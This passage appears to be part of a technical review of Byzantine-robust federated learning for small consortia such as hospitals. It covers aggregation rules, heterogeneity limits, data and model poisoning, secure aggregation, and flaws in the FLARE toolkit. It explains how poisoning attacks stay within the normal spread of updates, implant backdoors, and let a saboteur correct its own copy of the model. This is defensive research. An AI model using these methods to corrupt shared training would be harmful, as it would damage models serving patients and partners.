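Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many participants the server must draw to keep an honest majority throughout training. For T rounds, an honest share α and a desired probability of success P, it is enough to draw

ln(4T / (1 − P)) / D + 2, where D = −½ ln(4α(1 − α)),

with the fraction rounded up. For 500 rounds and a 99 per cent chance of success, this comes to 26 participants if 90 per cent are honest, 57 if 80 per cent are, and 143 if 70 per cent are.

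The formula doesn't depend on the size of the whole group, so a company training on a thousand phones can leave most of them out of any round. For 20 hospitals, all three figures exceed the size of the group, so by the formula the server would have to ask all of them. The formula overestimates the number needed in groups this small. Exact counting shows that 13 hospitals are enough when six of the 20 are Byzantine, but that is still most of the group.

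Allouah and colleagues also proved that if a server relies on random draws alone and its sample is smaller than the formula recommends by more than a constant factor, the risk of a bad round exceeds the chosen limit. In their experiment on recognising handwritten characters, 30 of 150 participants were Byzantine. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 participants per round, about half the recommended number.

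Even when the sample is large enough, the server must set f̂ high enough to allow for unlucky draws, which raises the lower bound on κ. In another experiment, 15 of 150 participants were Byzantine and the server drew 26. A typical draw would contain two or three Byzantine participants, but the server had to set f̂ to 11 for the guarantee to hold. Chen and colleagues' formula then gives a κ of at least 0.92 in a round with three Byzantine participants. If all 150 took part and f̂ were 15, the lower bound would be 0.125.

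### Reusing the updates of absent participants

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, proposed that the server keep the latest contribution from every participant and apply the robust rule to all of these contributions in each round. The Byzantine share of the contributions then doesn't depend on which participants are drawn. If six of 20 hospitals are Byzantine, they supply six of the 20 contributions, even in a round when all five hospitals drawn are Byzantine.

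Their method, DeMoA, stores each participant's momentum, a running total of its recent gradients in which older ones count for less. Momentum smooths out random variation, which makes it harder for attackers to hide small but persistent changes in it. If p is the probability that the server draws a given participant and a is the weight on new gradients, a participant that the server draws updates its momentum m with its new gradient g:

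m ← (1 − ap)m + ag.

For everyone else, the server only multiplies the stored value by (1 − ap), so an absent hospital's influence gradually fades. The participants send no more data than before, but the server has to store a separate list for each participant, with one number per model parameter.

Otsuka and colleagues proved that DeMoA works for any p, and that the error which remains after long training doesn't grow as participation falls. The proof requires the Byzantine share to be below both one half and

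1 / (60c(B² + a(1 − p))).

Here c measures the weakness of the aggregation rule, and B measures how much the differences between participants' gradients grow with the size of the average gradient. The condition can be severe for small groups, although Otsuka and colleagues call it mild because the limit doesn't shrink to zero even when participation is very low. In their example, with c = 10, B = 0 and a = 1, a participation rate of 10 per cent requires the Byzantine share to be below one in 540, so a group of 25 couldn't meet the condition with even one Byzantine member. A smaller a, which the theorem prescribes for long training on noisy data, loosens the limit.

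The experiments were much more encouraging than the proof. Five of 25 participants were Byzantine, and Otsuka and colleagues tried five attacks. With 10 per cent participation on CIFAR-10, two standard methods collapsed in the first pass through the data, when Byzantine participants were in the majority, even though both methods used a robust aggregation rule. With 50 per cent participation on handwritten digits, they collapsed by the fourth pass. DeMoA kept training and reached the highest accuracy in most settings. Otsuka and colleagues attribute its poor results with some aggregation rules to combinations of attackers and absences that those rules could not withstand. They have not yet tested attacks designed to exploit the stored values.

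Later tests by Saranraj and colleagues show that the memory can reduce accuracy. They combined a similar store with their own aggregation rule and trained with 20 participants on CIFAR-10. With no attackers and two participants per round, accuracy after ten rounds was 23 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the same rule without the store. With random selection, about seven of the 20 participants would on average not yet have been chosen, so the server had nothing recent from them. Extending the tests from 10 to 25 rounds raised the accuracy of the method with the store by an average of 13 percentage points across all settings, more than for any of the six alternatives.

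With ten participants per round, the store helped only when attackers were numerous. At a Byzantine share of 30 per cent, it raised accuracy after ten rounds from 32 to 36 per cent, but at every lower share it reduced accuracy. A consortium of 20 hospitals that can persuade all of them to take part in every round does not need the store.

### A rule for about a dozen organisations

Most of these methods come from research on larger groups. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule designed for collaborations between organisations, and its supplement gives the expected size as "only a dozen clients". The rule still assumes an honest majority.

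In FedSECA, the server compares participants' updates in pairs to see whether they move most parameters in the same direction. Participants that agree with more of the others get more weight in a vote on whether each parameter should rise or fall, and the server averages only the changes in the winning direction. It also uses medians to limit large changes, so that attackers cannot win just by sending bigger ones, and ignores the smallest 90 per cent of the changes in each update.

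Benjamin and colleagues tested the theoretical limit of one half with 64 participants, of which 8, 17, 31, 34 or 40 were Byzantine. Training remained stable with 31 attackers and 33 honest participants, but collapsed once attackers were in the majority. However, all the participants drew their images from the same distribution, which made honest updates unusually easy to recognise.

They also varied the size of the group from 5 to 200, without any attackers. FedSECA was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than the mean with five participants and 2.7 points less accurate with ten, but 7.2 points more accurate with 200. Both methods became less accurate as the group grew, because the same 50,000 images were divided among more participants. The test therefore shows that FedSECA loses little accuracy in small groups with similar data, but not how group size affects resistance to attack.

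The tests closest to a real consortium had five, six or seven participants with differing data, two of them Byzantine in each test. Two is the most that any rule can be guaranteed to withstand in a group of five. Benjamin and colleagues rated each method by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases. On CIFAR-10 with five participants, FedSECA averaged 0.78 across seven attacks and a test without attackers, while the best of the ten other robust rules averaged 0.51.

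The group of six trained on photographs of skin lesions, divided by the hospital and device that produced them. FedSECA never collapsed there, but it averaged only 0.52, and the best alternative averaged 0.51. Without attackers, FedSECA scored 0.51, while the plain mean scored 0.77. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the rule discards fine details that the model needs to tell similar lesions apart.

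## Telling a dishonest participant from an unusual one

The fine details that FedSECA discards may be what an unusual hospital has to contribute. Suppose that nine of ten hospitals treat adults and the tenth treats children. For one parameter, the nine each send 1 and the children's hospital sends −3, because children's lungs look different on an X-ray. If all ten are honest, the right result is their mean, 0.6. But if the tenth hospital is Byzantine and sends −3, the right result is 1, the mean of the other nine. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so returning 1 risks ignoring the children's data and returning 0.6 risks letting an attacker move the model. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is 0.8, which is wrong by 0.2 in both cases.

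Knowing that at least nine of the ten hospitals are honest doesn't show whether the suspicious one is dishonest or just unusual, because the other nine have no data on children. Checking how it trains doesn't show this either, since a Byzantine hospital can follow the agreed training procedure using invented X-rays.

Most robust rules discount updates that are far from the others, even though the participants who sent them may be honest. Benjamin and colleagues criticise Krum and the median for this, since differences in data are a main reason for collaborating. Centred clipping is more lenient. The server starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and moves any update that lies more than a fixed distance away back to that distance before taking the mean. If the reference point is 1 and the distance is also 1, the −3 counts as 0 and the result is 0.9. A participant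 with a distant update therefore keeps only a little influence, whether it is an honest children's hospital or an attacker.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, showed that centred clipping can give biased results, and that it can fail when data differ strongly and many participants are Byzantine. In their alternative, an update beyond a certain distance does not affect the result. This stops distant attackers more reliably, but it also excludes the update of an honest hospital beyond that distance.

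### Attacks within the normal spread

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can avoid looking like an outlier. In the A Little Is Enough attack, the attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then sends a value slightly to one side of the mean. In the mimic attack, the attacker copies an honest participant's update exactly. If four dishonest hospitals out of ten all copy the same honest one, that hospital's patient data counts five times, and no filter can tell the copies from the original update.

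The min-max attack shows how heterogeneity helps attackers. The attacker moves its update as far as it can in a harmful direction, but keeps the update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. If four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the attacker can only choose a value between 0.9 and 1.2. If an honest children's hospital also sends −3, the attacker can choose any value between −3 and 1.2.

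Measuring distances between updates can also miss attacks on a model's fairness. *Fairis* (2026) deals with attacks that keep accuracy close to normal but, for example, make the model miss more cases of pneumonia in one group of patients. The false updates resemble honest ones in size and in their effect on accuracy, so Krum, the median and the trimmed mean can't detect them. *Fairis* proposes weighting participants by a fairness score instead.

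The size of an update is an even less reliable sign of dishonesty if the consortium tries to serve all its members equally well. One method, q-fair learning, enlarges the updates of participants for whom the model still performs badly. *FUSE* (2026) points out that an honest hospital with unusual patients will then send a very large update, just as an attacker might. Its solution needs a small set of trusted, labelled data.

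### How differences lower the limit of one half

The guarantees described so far assume that the variance between honest participants' gradients never exceeds a fixed number, G², whatever the current model. Even very simple problems can violate this assumption. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts a patient's score as w times a measurement. One hospital has a patient with measurement 1 and score 0, and another has a patient with measurement 0 and score 1. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and score, the first hospital's gradient is w and the second's is always 0. Their variance is w²/4, which has no upper limit.

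Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore used a looser condition that lets the variance grow with the average gradient. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest participant i and ḡ is the average over all honest participants, the condition is

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

G measures the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B measures how quickly disagreement grows with the average gradient. In the two-hospital example, ḡ is w/2 and its square is w²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

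Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a result within any fixed error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0, this is the usual limit of one half. The table shows how many Byzantine participants the limit allows for larger values of B.

| Participants | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 | B² = 3 | B² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
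| 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 49 | 33 | 24 | 19 | 9 |

A simplified version of their proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that one parameter affects only the diagnosis of children, and that six of the ten hospitals have no child patients, so their gradients for it are always zero. The gradients from hospitals 1 and 2 indicate that the parameter should be 0, and those from hospitals 9 and 10 indicate that it should be 100. One of these pairs is Byzantine, but the server doesn't know which. Eight hospitals are honest, but only two of them have relevant data, the same number as the attackers. Whatever value the server chooses will be wrong by at least 50 in one of the two cases, and the error could be much larger, because the attackers could have chosen a million instead of 100.

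The two honest hospitals that treat children each have gradient g, and the other six honest hospitals have gradient 0. The eight gradients have average g/4 and variance 3g²/16, which is three times the square of the average, so B² = 3. If f of n hospitals are dishonest and f of the honest ones treat children, the same calculation gives B² = n/f − 2, or equivalently f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee a good model. Allouah and colleagues also proved that the remaining error can't be guaranteed to fall below

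G²/(8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. With three Byzantine hospitals out of ten, the second fraction is 0.75 if B² = 0 and 3 if B² = 1. Ten hospitals can tolerate three attackers at B² = 1, but the lowest error they can be sure of is four times as high.

Allouah and colleagues ran an experiment on handwritten digits in which each of ten honest participants had images of only one digit. They added between one and nine Byzantine participants, which reversed the direction of their updates. All four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. Unlike the old limit of one half, the new limit can explain this, though only roughly, because G and B are hard to determine. A consortium would find them even harder to determine, since it would need to know which gradients were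 honest.

Existing rules may not reach the new limit either. Allouah and colleagues proved that training works if κB² is below 1. For the trimmed mean with one Byzantine hospital out of ten, the published bound on κ is 0.84, so their proof covers values of B² up to about 1.2. The theoretical limit on B² in this case is 8.

### When the honest data overlap

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that for convex problems, where any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, a server can recover the honest participants' best model exactly if and only if the data overlap enough to have a property called 2f-redundancy. With n participants, of whom up to f may be dishonest, this means that every group of n − 2f participants has the same best model as all n. For example, if up to two of ten hospitals may be dishonest, any six must have the same best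 model as all ten.

Their proof shows how strict this is. Suppose all ten hospitals are honest. The server can't rule out that hospital 3 is Byzantine but behaving honestly, in which case the right model would be the best one for the other nine. The server's result must therefore be the best model both for all ten and for those nine. At the best model for a group, the group's gradients add up to zero. If the ten gradients add up to zero and the nine do too, hospital 3's gradient must be zero. The same is true of every other hospital, so no other model could be better for any of them than the shared one.

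Organisations with different data can still have this redundancy, depending on how the data differ. Hospitals with different patients can have it if the same signs on an X-ray mean the same disease everywhere. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that it is enough for any n − 2f honest participants to have the information needed to solve the problem. To withstand one Byzantine hospital out of ten (n = 10, f = 1), any eight must have enough information without the other two. At least three hospitals must then treat children, since otherwise some group of eight would have no child patients. In general, at least 2f + 1 hospitals must have data on each type of patient. A hospital that joins because nobody else has its type of patient breaks the condition even for f = 1. Hospitals that would diagnose the same X-ray differently also break it,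 because no single model can be best for all of them.

Exact redundancy is unlikely even among similar hospitals, because their records vary randomly. Liu and colleagues therefore defined an approximate version. If reducing any group of n − f participants to n − 2f of them moves the best model by at most ε, some method can get within 2ε of the right model. No method can be guaranteed to get within ε unless this condition holds. The more a consortium depends on a few unusual members, the larger ε is.

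Without any redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya could offer only a weaker guarantee. If two of ten hospitals are Byzantine, their method finds a model whose total error across some group of six honest hospitals is no higher than the lowest total error that any model could achieve across all eight. The guarantee doesn't cover the other two honest hospitals, which may well be the unusual ones.

### Tests on data from real hospitals

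Most experiments create heterogeneity by dividing one dataset unevenly. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, instead used three medical datasets divided by where the data came from. Four hospitals had records of heart disease, six regions had survival data on breast cancer patients, and six centres had photographs of skin lesions. Malkani trained simple linear models on each dataset with several aggregation rules, and made each participant the attacker in turn.

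The table shows results with no attackers when the server was set to guard against one. The figures for heart disease are the percentage of patients the model classified correctly. Those for breast cancer show how often the model ranked two patients' survival in the right order, and those for skin lesions are the average accuracy across types of lesion. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Malkani didn't run Krum or MultiKrum on the heart data because Krum's original condition requires at least five participants.

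| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| MultiKrum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Robust rules didn't always reduce accuracy. On the heart data, the median and centred clipping did better than the mean. On the skin data, most of the robust rules did clearly worse than the mean, but centred clipping lost almost no accuracy.

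Both small and large participants lost influence. On the heart data, the Swiss hospital, with only 30 patients for training, had about half of an equal share of influence under the median. On the skin data, the largest centre had 53 per cent of the images but also only about half of an equal share. Its updates were far from those of the smaller centres, which were closer to each other. Under the geometric median, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 77 to 91 per cent, while average accuracy over all the images fell. MultiKrum left out one centre, which lowered the overall score by only 1.6 points but lowered the score at the worst-served centre from 43.8 to 36.8.

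If one centre has more than half of the images, a median weighted by number of images is just that centre's update. At the second-largest skin centre, accuracy was 74 per cent with a weighted mean but 43 per cent with the weighted median. Under most attacks by the largest centre, the model did no better than guessing, even though the other five centres were honest.

Malkani also tested an attack within the normal spread, in which the false update was one standard deviation from the honest mean. On the heart data, this was the mildest attack on average. But the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points under the median and almost nothing under the plain mean. The median defence made this attack more harmful because a small shift in the order of the values can change which one is in the middle.

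Excluding an honest hospital by mistake can reduce accuracy as much as an attack. When Cleveland, the largest hospital in the heart dataset, became Byzantine, accuracy under median aggregation fell by about 19 points. Malkani repeated the training without Cleveland and accuracy fell by the same amount, so nearly all the damage came from losing Cleveland's honest data.

The excluded hospital can lose even more. Malkani compared how well the models worked on a hospital's own patients when it took part and when it did not. The largest loss from not taking part was 34 percentage points on the heart data, for the Hungarian hospital, and 42 points on the skin data. These are the most extreme results among many combinations of hospital and rule, and some test sets were tiny, with 89 patients for the Hungarian hospital and 16 for the Swiss one. More complex models might also behave differently.

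### Mixing updates before combining them

The main technical response to the problem is nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server averages each update with those closest to it before applying a robust rule. It works best when every participant differs from every other. Suppose ten honest hospitals have different specialities, and each raises a different one of ten parameters by 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged. Before any mixing, the mean for every parameter is 0.1, but the median is 0 because nine of the ten values are 0, so using the median would leave the model unchanged.

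With f̂ = 2, mixing replaces each update with the average of eight updates, including itself. If the server chooses evenly among the others, which are all equally close, each parameter is 0.125 in eight of the mixed updates and 0 in the other two. The median is now 0.125, close to the honest mean.

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. They also tried an older method called bucketing, in which the server puts updates into random groups and averages each group first. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the best result it reached during training. Without attackers or defences, accuracy was 98 per cent.

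| Rule | By itself | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing prevented the worst failures, but accuracy still fell by about 20 to 30 points. It also wasn't the best choice against every attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92 per cent accuracy without mixing and 81 per cent with it. Bucketing is even less suitable for small consortia. If a server divides four hospitals into two pairs, a single attacker corrupts half of the averages.

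Mixing still depends on the server's choice of f̂, and its proofs cover a smaller share of Byzantine participants than the limit of 1/(2 + B²) allows. Malkani's tests didn't include mixing, so they don't show how well it would work on the same hospital data.

Mixing also does little for a single unusual hospital. In the example with nine adult hospitals and one children's hospital, with f̂ = 1, the server averages the children's hospital's −3 with eight of the 1s and gets 0.56. The other nine updates remain at 1, so the median is still 1 and the children's hospital still has no influence.

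## Contracts, identity and monitoring as reasons to expect honesty

Updates alone don't show whether an odd hospital is dishonest or just unusual, but a consortium also knows who its members are, has signed contracts with them and can take them to court. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two colleagues, 2021; two of the four worked at Google) makes the strongest case for relying on these safeguards. It concludes that poisoning is not a serious risk for organisations that train together, even when the server uses the plain mean. The paper supports this conclusion with tests for data poisoning, but only with argument for model poisoning.

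### Data poisoning in a group of 50

The experiment simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round. Each organisation held data from the same number of users, such as a bank's customers. The attacker controlled a small share of the users but none of the organisations. Each of the attacker's users supplied 100 times as much data as an average user, all with false labels. The false label was either set by a fixed rule or was the one to which a substitute model assigned the lowest probability.

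Shejwalkar and colleagues tried spreading the false users evenly across the organisations and concentrating them in a few. Both arrangements had a negligible effect on accuracy. When the false users were spread evenly, the honest users in each organisation outweighed them, and when they were concentrated, the honest organisations outweighed the corrupted ones.

Suppose the attacker controls one user in a thousand, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. If these users are spread evenly across the organisations, about 9 per cent of each organisation's data is false. If they all belong to one organisation, they make up 5 per cent of its users but supply about 84 per cent of its data. That organisation is then effectively Byzantine, but as one of 50 it has only 2 per cent of the influence on an unweighted mean. One corrupted member would have 10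 per cent of the influence among ten hospitals and 25 per cent among the four centres of the Cancer AI Alliance.

Larger shares can do real damage. In Yin and colleagues' test, reversing the labels on two of 40 machines lowered the plain mean's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label changes can insert a backdoor even when the server uses state-of-the-art defences.

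### Model poisoning

To alter updates directly, which is called model poisoning, an outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and stay in its systems for much of the training. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely because professionals maintain these organisations' software. They don't see large data thefts as evidence to the contrary, since the thieves leave quickly and copy information without altering the systems. Dishonest organisations would have to collude and risk a breach of contract, or one would have to hack and risk prosecution. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore called model poisoning between organisations impractical and did not test it.

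Whether the organisations are honest matters because a single participant can control a plain mean of the updates by altering its own. Training across phones is fairly safe from this attack because the server rarely selects a phone that the attacker controls. Organisations don't have this protection because all of them take part in every round.

The argument also doesn't justify using the mean. Suppose contracts and good security reduce each of ten hospitals' chance of being Byzantine to 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is Byzantine, which is enough to corrupt the mean, is still 9.6 per cent. The median is much safer because corrupting it would take at least five Byzantine hospitals, and the chance of that is only about one in 40 million.

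Newer benchmarks confirm that the mean fails when participants do alter their updates. Zhang and colleagues tried eight model-poisoning attacks on handwritten digits, with every participant taking part in every round. Accuracy with the mean averaged 62 per cent under these attacks, compared with an average of 95 per cent across all the rules they tested without attacks. They also tried seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, some of which altered both data and updates. These succeeded against the mean 77 per cent of the time on digits and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10.

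Attackers may not need to collude either. *XFED* (2026) introduced a model-poisoning attack in which the attackers act separately, and tested it with organisations as well as phones. The damage grew as the share of malicious participants rose from 1 to 30 per cent.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that many attacks become weaker and less stable under realistic conditions. This seems to support Shejwalkar and colleagues, but the conditions were typical of federated learning between phones, not organisations. The server drew ten of 100 participants at random each round, and at most ten of the 100 were malicious. Chen, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four in a given draw. In a consortium of ten organisations that all take part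 in every round, the attacker would need to control only four.

None of these experiments measures how often real organisations become Byzantine. That frequency depends on who controls them, what they share, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

### Who controls each participant

A consortium can check its participants' identities far better than a federated network of phones can. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes how NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning, authenticates each participant, so a stranger can't simply join as another hospital. The toolkit also limits what each role may do, encrypts the connections and keeps an audit log.

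These checks show which account sent an update, but not who controls the account. In a Sybil attack, one actor operates several identities and so gets several votes. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that real systems protect adequately against this. Inventing a hospital is much harder than opening a fake phone account, but one actor can also control several real organisations. Several hospitals may be subsidiaries of one company, or several small clinics may pay the same reseller to run the training.

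Suppose one company owns five of ten hospitals, the other five have separate owners, and each owner independently has a 10 per cent chance of being Byzantine. If the company is Byzantine, half of the participants are too, so the risk of losing the honest majority is 10 per cent. With ten separate owners, it would be 0.16 per cent. If the consortium instead gave each of the six owners one vote, the risk would be 1.6 per cent. But the company would then have only a sixth of the votes even if it had half of the patients, so the model might serve those patients less well.

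Software can also look for participants that behave too much alike. FoolsGold, one of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, gives less weight to participants whose updates have been similar over many rounds. However, two honest hospitals with similar patients may look the same as two accounts run by one attacker. FoolsGold is also poorly suited to small groups. *XFED* found that it performs badly with few attackers and improves as their number grows. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested backdoors in a simulated group of ten organisations that all took part in every round. The attack succeeded against FoolsGold more than 60 per cent of the time. Defence was still possible in a group this small, as the paper's own method, FeRA, reduced the success rate to between 1 and 2 per cent.

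The system that checks identities can have flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes one in FLARE's Dashboard, which manages users. In versions of the toolkit before 2.7.2, an attacker without an account could bypass the authorisation checks. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and says the possible consequences include attackers gaining higher privileges and tampering with data. A consortium using an affected version could not be sure that each account still belonged to the hospital named on it.

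### Shared suppliers and software

Separately owned hospitals can be compromised together if they share a supplier. Suppose six of ten hospitals use the same company to run their training computers, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking control of all six through that company. The risk of losing the honest majority is then at least 5 per cent, however careful the hospitals are themselves. If each hospital also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being Byzantine for other reasons, the total risk is 5.2 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent without the shared company.

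Using more suppliers doesn't always reduce the risk of losing the honest majority. The table shows this risk if each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of compromise and nothing else goes wrong.

| How ten hospitals share suppliers | Risk of losing the honest majority |
|---|---|
| All ten use one supplier | 5% |
| Six use one supplier, four run their own systems | 5% |
| Five use one supplier, five use another | 9.75% |
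| Four use one supplier, three use a second, three use a third | 0.7% |

Two suppliers with five hospitals each are worse than one, because a break-in at either can make half of the participants Byzantine. With three suppliers, the attacker needs to break into two. The consortium should therefore ensure that no supplier serves half or more of its members. The same applies to cloud accounts if one administrator's password gives access to several hospitals' systems.

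Members can choose different cloud companies, but they usually all run the same training software so that their systems work together. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes a flaw in how FLARE versions before 2.7.2 converted incoming messages into usable data. A malicious message might make the receiving computer run the attacker's code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and shows that the attacker needs only low privileges, so an ordinary participant's account might be enough.

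Such a flaw weakens the argument from data thefts, because an attacker who can run code can change a system as well as copy from it. One Byzantine participant might take over other participants or the server, and an honest majority doesn't protect against a dishonest server. Professional maintenance helps, since a hospital that installed version 2.7.2 no longer had either flaw, but all the hospitals that delay the update are exposed to the same attack at the same time.

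### Noticing a breach

A contract can deter misconduct only if someone is likely to notice it and trace it to the right member. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attacks that degrade the whole model usually show up in ordinary performance measures because the drop in performance is large.

A careful attacker can keep the loss of accuracy small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent after an attack. Its owners have no reliable benchmark, so they assume this is the highest accuracy it can reach. Hospitals can compare the shared model with models they train alone, but the comparison shows only whether collaboration helped, not how much better an honest collaboration would have been.

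Accuracy is even less useful for detecting targeted attacks, which NIST calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". When Zhang and colleagues raised the attackers' share from 10 to 48 per cent in tests with three backdoor attacks, the backdoors generally worked more often, but ordinary accuracy barely changed. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have had no reason to investigate.

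The consortium could check the data instead, but federated learning makes this difficult. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, published in June 2025 by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that nobody can compare the sources with each other or examine the data as a whole. Even the credibility of a source may be hard to establish. It suggests that the server ask for statistics about each dataset, or test whether adding a participant's update improves the model. But a dishonest hospital can invent the statistics, and the test needs trusted data.

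An audit log may show that a hospital's account sent a harmful update, but not whether a manager, an employee, an intruder or a faulty script was responsible. The hospital can also say that unusual patients explain the update, and the update itself doesn't disprove this.

A contract can give auditors the right to visit the hospital, where they could rerun the training on its X-rays and compare the result with the logged update. They could then check a sample of the X-rays against patient records, which would reveal invented images that cannot be detected from the updates alone. This is the best reason to think that known organisations are safer than anonymous phones. However, the auditors would need access to the confidential records that the hospitals adopted federated learning to protect, and the hospital would need to have kept the exact data and settings from that round.

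### When privacy hides the evidence

Privacy protection can also remove the updates from the log. Updates sometimes reveal information about patients, so many systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only their total. In one common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

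If nine hospitals send 1 and the tenth sends −19, the server gets only the total, −10. The total may look wrong, but any of the ten could have sent the false update. The server can't calculate the median, because that requires the separate values. An auditor can't use the masked updates in the log unless the hospitals reveal their random numbers, which would also expose the updates.

Leaving out one hospital at a time doesn't solve the problem. If the server learns the total both with and without hospital 3, the difference is hospital 3's update, so the server gets its evidence by exposing data that was meant to stay private. Cryptographic methods can check some properties of an update without revealing it, but ordinary secure aggregation doesn't do this.

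*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) describes a system for hospitals and banks that hides even more. Participants train in pairs, using cryptography so that neither sees the other's data or the model. Each pair then splits one joint update between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. The design assumes that regulation and formal agreements make participants follow the protocol, and that the two members of a pair don't collude. The pairs change every round to make collusion harder. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini leave defence against poisoning to future work. The system keeps no readable individual updates that could show which participant broke an agreement.

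The Spanish and European guidance has the same conflict. It recommends countering poisoning by checking participants' updates for statistical outliers, but it also requires safeguards if the updates could reveal personal data. One such safeguard, secure aggregation, prevents the server from checking for outliers. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' survey of nine industrial platforms, four list secure aggregation but only two list any defence against poisoning.

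### Whether liability deters

When updates are combined with a plain mean, a company that sabotages the shared model can undo the damage in its own copy, even though it receives the same model as everyone else. In the example with ten hospitals, the attacker knows that it sent −19 and sees that the mean is −1. It multiplies −1 by 10 and subtracts −19 to get 9, the sum of the nine honest updates, so their mean is 1. It can then add 1 to its private copy, while the other nine hospitals receive −1. This works even with secure aggregation. The correction becomes less exact in later rounds, because the honest hospitals then train from the damaged model.

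Competitors may have a motive to cheat. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves mention that a company could gain an advantage by slightly reducing the accuracy of a rival's service. Liability may still deter them, since a drug company that its partners caught cheating could lose more than it gained. But a small loss of accuracy is hard to prove, and one company can cause it alone.

The contract makes the hospital liable, but an employee who changes the training script may be angry with the hospital or working for someone else. Criminal law and the threat of dismissal may still deter the employee, and the contract gives the hospital a reason to supervise its staff. An employee of a shared supplier could do more damage, because they may have access to several hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly consider an insider at an app company a more plausible way to gain control of many phones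 than a network of hacked devices. But such an insider could probably also control the server, which most research on poisoning assumes to be honest.

An intruder has signed no contract and may be out of reach of the courts. A penalty cannot deter honest mistakes, such as swapping two columns of diagnoses, though it can encourage hospitals to check for them. Contracts are therefore most useful against deliberate misconduct by an organisation's own management, provided that the penalty and the chance of detection are high enough to outweigh the gain.

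### What a clean record would show

GCVE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24178*, which cover the two FLARE flaws, reproduce assessments by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that list no known attacks. The GCVE entry dates from 29 April 2026, one day after the flaw became public, so it provides little evidence about what happened later.

A longer record without incidents would also be weak evidence of safety, because few consortia exist. Suppose 20 consortia each trained for a year and none reported an attack. If each had a 14 per cent chance of being attacked that year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none was, so the clean record would not rule out a risk that high. This assumes that the consortia notice and report every attack. If they noticed and reported only half, the same record would not rule out a risk of 28 per cent. They may notice far fewer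 than half of the attacks that insert backdoors or slightly reduce accuracy.

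## Honest majorities in sparse networks

Without a server, an honest majority overall doesn't guarantee one among each participant's neighbours. Suppose a hundred organisations each have five neighbours, and ten of the hundred are Byzantine. Those ten have 50 links in total, and three of these links are enough to give an honest participant mostly Byzantine neighbours. In the worst layout, 16 honest participants are therefore in this position. Even in a random layout, an average of 0.6 honest participants per network have mostly Byzantine neighbours.

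### Gossip averaging

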